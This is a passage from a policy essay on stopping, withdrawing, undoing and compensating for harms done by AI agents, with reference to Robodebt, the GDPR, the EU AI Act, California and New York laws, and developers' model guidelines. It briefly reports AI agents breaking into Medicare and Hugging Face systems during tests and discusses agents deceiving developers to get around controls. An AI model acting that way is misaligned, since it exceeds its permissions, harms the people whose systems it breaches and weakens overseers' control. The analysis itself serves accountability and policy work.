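In this example, she will supervise only if the co-payment exceeds 40% or the deductible exceeds $1,100. Charges that high leave her with much of the loss she bought insurance to avoid, while modest ones leave her as careless as free rollback does. A deductible also stops giving her a reason to supervise once it is used up. If the agent's mistakes use it up in March, any more that year cost her nothing.

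A flat insurance premium gives users no reason to check their agents' purchases, because they pay the same amount whether they check or not. A premium that rises after each year of heavy claims would give them a reason, and so would a discount for users who can show that they check. Both depend on the insurer having access to reliable records.

Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began randomly assigning American families to different plans in the 1970s, found that people who paid part of the cost used less care, cutting back on useful care about as much as on less useful care. A rollback deductible might similarly discourage people from reporting a real $30 error that the developer needs to hear about. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) concluded that wider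 insurance cover had led to more deaths among American motorists. Drivers have far more reason to be careful than someone whose agent is ordering linen, so moral hazard seems a serious worry here.

Even with well-chosen charges, hotels that share a model may all claim on the same day. Insurers cope with losses that happen to different customers at different times, but they may refuse to cover simultaneous losses or cap what they will pay.

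The other problem is who pays the deductible. Chan and colleagues have in mind the agent's user, who can reasonably bear some of the loss. A hotel guest whose room the agent cancelled should not have to pay to get it back, or lose her remedy because the hotel is uninsured. Compulsory motor insurance handles this fairly well in many countries, since an injured pedestrian can claim in full and the insurer then recovers any excess from the driver. A scheme for agents that write to the public could do the same.

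### Paying for Robodebt

Compensation for Robodebt has taken years longer than the scheme ran. The first settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and two affected people asked to reopen the case. The government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says to expect fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Some people will therefore wait about 13 years from the first debt demands.

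People whose money the government wrongly took can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything further. People who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which might award up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who received only a letter querying their income get nothing.

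The fixed payment is quick, but it gives everyone the same sum, whether their harm lasted a week or a year. The individual assessment is fairer if people have evidence. One person objected that those in severe hardship often couldn't afford a doctor at the time, so they have no medical record now. The judge expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents.

The administrator, a law firm, expects to spend A$56.9 million deciding who gets what, or about A$490 for each of the roughly 116,000 people who registered. The government pays these costs separately, up to A$60 million, so they don't reduce the A$475 million in compensation. However, a company that finances lawsuits will receive A$35 million of that compensation.

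Only 34.4% of those eligible registered, leaving out about 220,000 people. The judge thought the figure was weak evidence of whether people liked the settlement, since many of them struggle with official procedures of any kind. That seems a good reason not to make payment depend on registration. The 2021 settlement didn't, and the government already had records of the people it had taken money from. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

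National Australia Bank used its own records to pay people it had harmed. Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka* reports that payroll errors between 2012 and 2026 left 65,999 employees underpaid, and that the bank is completing repayments of A$169 million, including A$34 million in interest. If the bank can't find former employees, it sends their money to a government account where they can look for it. Distress is harder to calculate than back pay, but the fixed payments of A$1,750 didn't require calculating it.

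Compensating people on low incomes can also reduce their other support. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services announced changes so that the payments would not count as income when benefits are assessed. Services Australia still tells recipients to report changes in their savings, which can affect their benefits.

Headline totals can overstate how much cash people receive. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the redress at about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is the value of all the cancelled debts, and the government had collected less than half of them. If it refunded everything it collected, the cash paid to people comes to about A$1.34 billion before the financing company's share. Cancelling the debts mattered to the people who had received the demands, but it only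 removed false debts that should never have existed.

Neither total covers all the harm. People affected told reporters about lasting mental illness, divorce and bankruptcy. The settlement added a new group of claimants who became psychiatrically ill after a death to which a Robodebt demand had contributed. The judge described the suffering as something "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate."

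### Answering for the wrong

The Australian government paid for Robodebt with public money, some of it from taxes on the people it had wronged. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated individuals' conduct, and its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the scheme, and the other had misled the ombudsman who was investigating it. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) quotes Felicity de Somerville, who was disappointed but not surprised by the outcome. The scheme had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

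In Robodebt, the officials who had written memos and given advice could be identified. When an AI agent causes the harm, it is easier for everyone involved to blame someone or something else. After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend." That may be true, but people at the company had decided to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet. A full answer would include why they thought this was safe and what they have changed. Because an agent can't resign or pay damages, it was sensible for Albanese to complain to OpenAI's chief executive.

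People who have had such an answer may be readier to forgive, in Arendt's sense of releasing the wrongdoer, although they don't have to. For the sales manager, the hotel could begin with a letter to her employer, signed by the manager who chose to let the agent write to guests' companies. The letter would confirm that she had paid in full, explain how the mistake happened, and state that a person now checks every message about an unpaid bill. That manager should send her a copy and ask whether anyone else has heard the story.

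## What laws and developers' rules require

If the hotel is in the European Union, the law requires part of that letter to the employer. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Once the hotel corrects its record of the sales manager's bill, it must tell her employer and the booking site that copied the list. If she asks, it must also tell her who received the data.

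The duty doesn't cover people the employer has since talked to, and a separate article deals with compensation. But it does more for people outside the system than most of the newer AI laws, which mainly concern stopping a system or taking it off the market and contain very little about undoing what it did.

### Stopping and correcting high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 covers human oversight, Article 20 covers corrective action, Article 73 covers serious incidents and Article 93 covers general-purpose models.

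Under Article 14, the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market) must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

If a hotel chain's recruitment agent wrongly rejects 200 applicants, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a manager be able to reverse the rejections. But it doesn't require the agent to hold its messages for review, so if the rejections have already gone out, some applicants may have taken other jobs. The requirement that the system stop in a "safe state" may be more demanding. An agent that stops halfway through rescheduling an interview could leave the applicant with no appointment, so a provider might need to prepare compensating steps as well as a stop button. How much the provider must build is uncertain,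 because the duty extends only to what is "appropriate and proportionate".

Under Article 20, the provider of a system that doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall as actions on the product. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider must inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system, but Article 20 doesn't require anyone to tell the 200 applicants.

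Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The usual limit is 15 days, but it falls to 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This is one of the few places where the Act uses the word "irreversible", and here it shortens a deadline without requiring anyone to maintain a way to reverse what the system does. The deadline runs from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so taking three months to detect an incident does not breach it.

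Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, so it has little excuse for delaying the report until an investigation is over. The provider must also inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that restores an older model should therefore keep a complete copy of the faulty one.

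### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 20 do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them along with most other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points when it was written.

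Article 73 seems to bind hardly anyone until December 2027, even though the Omnibus didn't postpone it. The unofficial edition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

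That exemption could last for years. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027 can go on selling identical units without the stop procedure that Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may be short for agents, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. The exemption can also discourage safety improvements, since a provider that redesigns an old system to make it safer may have to meet every other requirement at once.

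The booking agent will probably never fall under these articles. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls within Annex III, and managing hotel reservations is not on that list. The European Commission says the Act's rules for systems and models also cover agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. It repeats an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. The Act probably requires the hotel to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to have a way of stopping that system from cancelling 200 bookings.

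The EU has banned AI systems that cause one kind of lasting harm. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The ban makes sense partly because nobody can retrieve an intimate image once strangers have copied it. A ban on agents in general would be much harder to justify, because their messages are mostly harmless.

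### Recalling a general-purpose model

The rules for general-purpose models matter more for most agents, because they apply to the underlying model whatever it is used for. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

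*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

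A recall would have the same limits as any other withdrawal of a model, but a structured dialogue could at least give customers time to prepare, which the American order suspending Fable 5 in June did not do.

The Commission has so far asked model providers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall view. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing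 and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A regulator in that position could order a recall only after journalists, victims or the developer had found the problem.

The companies already have a reporting duty. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, separately from Article 73. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives these providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. If the victim had been a European agency, the five-day limit would have required a first report by 17 August at the latest. That report would have gone to regulators, though, and the agency could still have been waiting to be told.

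The code also gives staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might start with vetted users and add others as monitoring results come in. The code's signatories promise to consider restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks become unacceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

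It is unclear whether any of this covers the incidents that prompted the questions, because they happened during tests. Some legal experts believe the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission's reading some support. That reading is sensible as policy, since a break-in by an unreleased model is no less harmful. A court may still find that a company can't withdraw a model from the market if the model was never on the market.

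The Omnibus has given the AI Office stronger enforcement powers where the same company, or group of companies, makes both the model and the system built on it. The office can inspect premises, order a company to keep documents and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €7.3 billion, each day of delay in making an ordered correction could cost up to €1 million. Daily penalties suit withdrawal orders better than a single fine because the harm also grows with each day of delay.

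### American state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they had the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." This requirement would have applied to training runs and copies under the developer's control, but not to weights that others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

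A year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and includes no shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

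These laws define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so two hundred false cancellations would not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in also injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53's most useful provision for rollback may be its penalty of up to $1 million for large developers that break their own published frameworks. If a framework promises staged release or a tested withdrawal plan, California can enforce that promise. But a developer can protect itself by promising little, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

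State AI laws may not last either, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States can still use their general powers, and Virkkunen told ECO that several were already investigating the recent incidents.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) tells the model to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes spread further when it works by itself. Stopping to ask a person is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. When waiting would hold up the work, Claude should look for a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, while it carries on with other work.

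The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to stay within an agreed scope, check that they have permission for a task's side effects, explain those effects, and make them easy to reverse where practical. They also tell models not to resist correction or shutdown.

The advice is good, and it applies to ordinary agents that the AI Act doesn't cover. But it is a set of instructions to a model, so it has the weakness that Fokou identified. Liu and colleagues also found that models often fail to decline tasks when they should. Neither document gives a customer any right against the hotel, and a user's permission for a side effect doesn't mean the person it affects has agreed to it.

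Companies also make public commitments in their safety frameworks, mostly about conditions a model must meet before it can move forward. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, required safeguards before the company released a model with dangerous capabilities, and also during development for the most dangerous models. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under such a rule, a company's commitment to careful staged releases depends on whether its competitors are careful too.

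The table shows what each rule requires. "Undo" here means restoring or reversing something the system did, and "repair" means helping people it affected.

| Rule | Stop | Withdraw | Undo | Repair | Applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 19 | No | No | No | Partly, by telling recipients of corrections | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No | Partly, since a person can reverse an output | No | No |
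| AI Act, Article 20 | Yes, by disabling | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only as a possible corrective action | No | No | In form, with little effect |
| AI Act, Article 93 | No | Yes, at the Commission's request | No | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | From January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No | Vetoed |
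| Anthropic's constitution | The model should not resist | No | Prefer reversible choices | No | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model should not resist | No | Where practical | No | Voluntary |

### Recalled cars and retrievable waste

Older laws can define a duty to reverse something much more exactly than this. In the United States, a car manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It must then write to the owners, generally within 60 days, and repair, replace or buy back the vehicles. The owner pays nothing if the car is no more than 15 years old. The manufacturer must report every quarter on how many cars it has fixed, and bankruptcy doesn't end its duty.

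Car recalls work because states register cars, so the manufacturer can find the owners, though a sizeable minority never bring their cars in. Software is easier to fix remotely. After one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise recalled and updated the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The recall protected other pedestrians, but the injured woman had to seek compensation separately. An agent's developer can usually reach its customers as easily as Cruise reached its cars, but nobody keeps a register of the people those customers' agents have written to. The operator's log has to serve as that register.

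France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste about 500 metres underground at Cigéo, a site that has not yet opened. A 2006 law requires the storage to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of later generations either to continue the project or to reconsider earlier choices, and it includes the possibility of retrieving containers already in place.

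The French rules also require operation to begin with a pilot phase that includes tests of retrieving containers, and only Parliament can authorise the final closure. The companies that produce the waste must set money aside in dedicated assets that their ordinary creditors can't claim. Under similar rules, before its agent writes to the public, the hotel chain would have to show that staff can restore a cancelled booking. It would also have to set aside money for second rooms, protected from its other creditors.

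The comparison is limited because waste stays where engineers put it, while a customer who gets a false cancellation soon makes other plans. The French duty is temporary because reversibility is expensive and keeping the tunnels open creates risks. A similar rule for agents would need different periods for different actions, perhaps a day for a hotel payment and several years for an entry in a credit file.

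### Whether the law should require more

The best argument for a legal duty is that the people it would protect can't bargain for that protection. Guests' relatives have no say in which vendor a hotel chooses, and the hotel has little reason to pay for a good undo function to protect them. A vendor whose agent holds every message for half an hour may also lose customers to one whose agent doesn't, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage. The rule would also make firms prepare early, for instance by labelling what an agent writes at the time, which is easier than searching for it years later.

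A general duty to make actions reversible would nevertheless be a mistake. No one can undo a message that a stranger has read, so the duty would either ban most useful agents or push vendors into calling a refund form "undo". Inspectors would struggle to tell such a form from a real undo. Even Sufi disagreed with many of the draft labels for his own scheme, and a company facing a fine would dispute every doubtful one.

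Undo can also conflict with privacy. To restore records, an operator has to keep old copies, which may include data that people have asked it to erase. If a guest has her details deleted at ten and a technician restores the nine o'clock copy at noon, her details come back. To prevent this, the operator would need to keep a separate list of erasures and repeat them after every restoration.

Small firms have a fair complaint about cost. If a tested recovery plan costs €30,000, the chain of 300 hotels pays €100 per hotel, while a family with one hotel pays the full amount. The Omnibus helps smaller companies partly through lower fines. For firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, the cap for most breaches is now a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. At 3%, a firm with a turnover of €150 million would face a fine of at most €4.5 million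 instead of €15 million.

But a family hotel's agent can send 200 false cancellations as easily as a chain's can, and the harm to guests is the same. Putting the expensive duties on the vendor would be fairer, because it can build a stop control, a message log and a holding queue once for all its customers. The hotel's remaining duties could depend on how many people its agent can contact. An agent limited to ten messages a day might need only a named person who answers complaints, while one that can write to thousands would also need insurance and a yearly test.

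Regulators could enforce duties like these without judging whether every action was reversible. An inspector could ask the operator to list everyone its agent wrote to on a chosen day, stop the agent while she watched, and restore one altered record without losing later changes. The inspector and the operator could both see the result of each test, and a small hotel could finish all three in a morning. The operator could decline to undo a sent message, but it would have to show how it would correct the message and who would pay for any loss.
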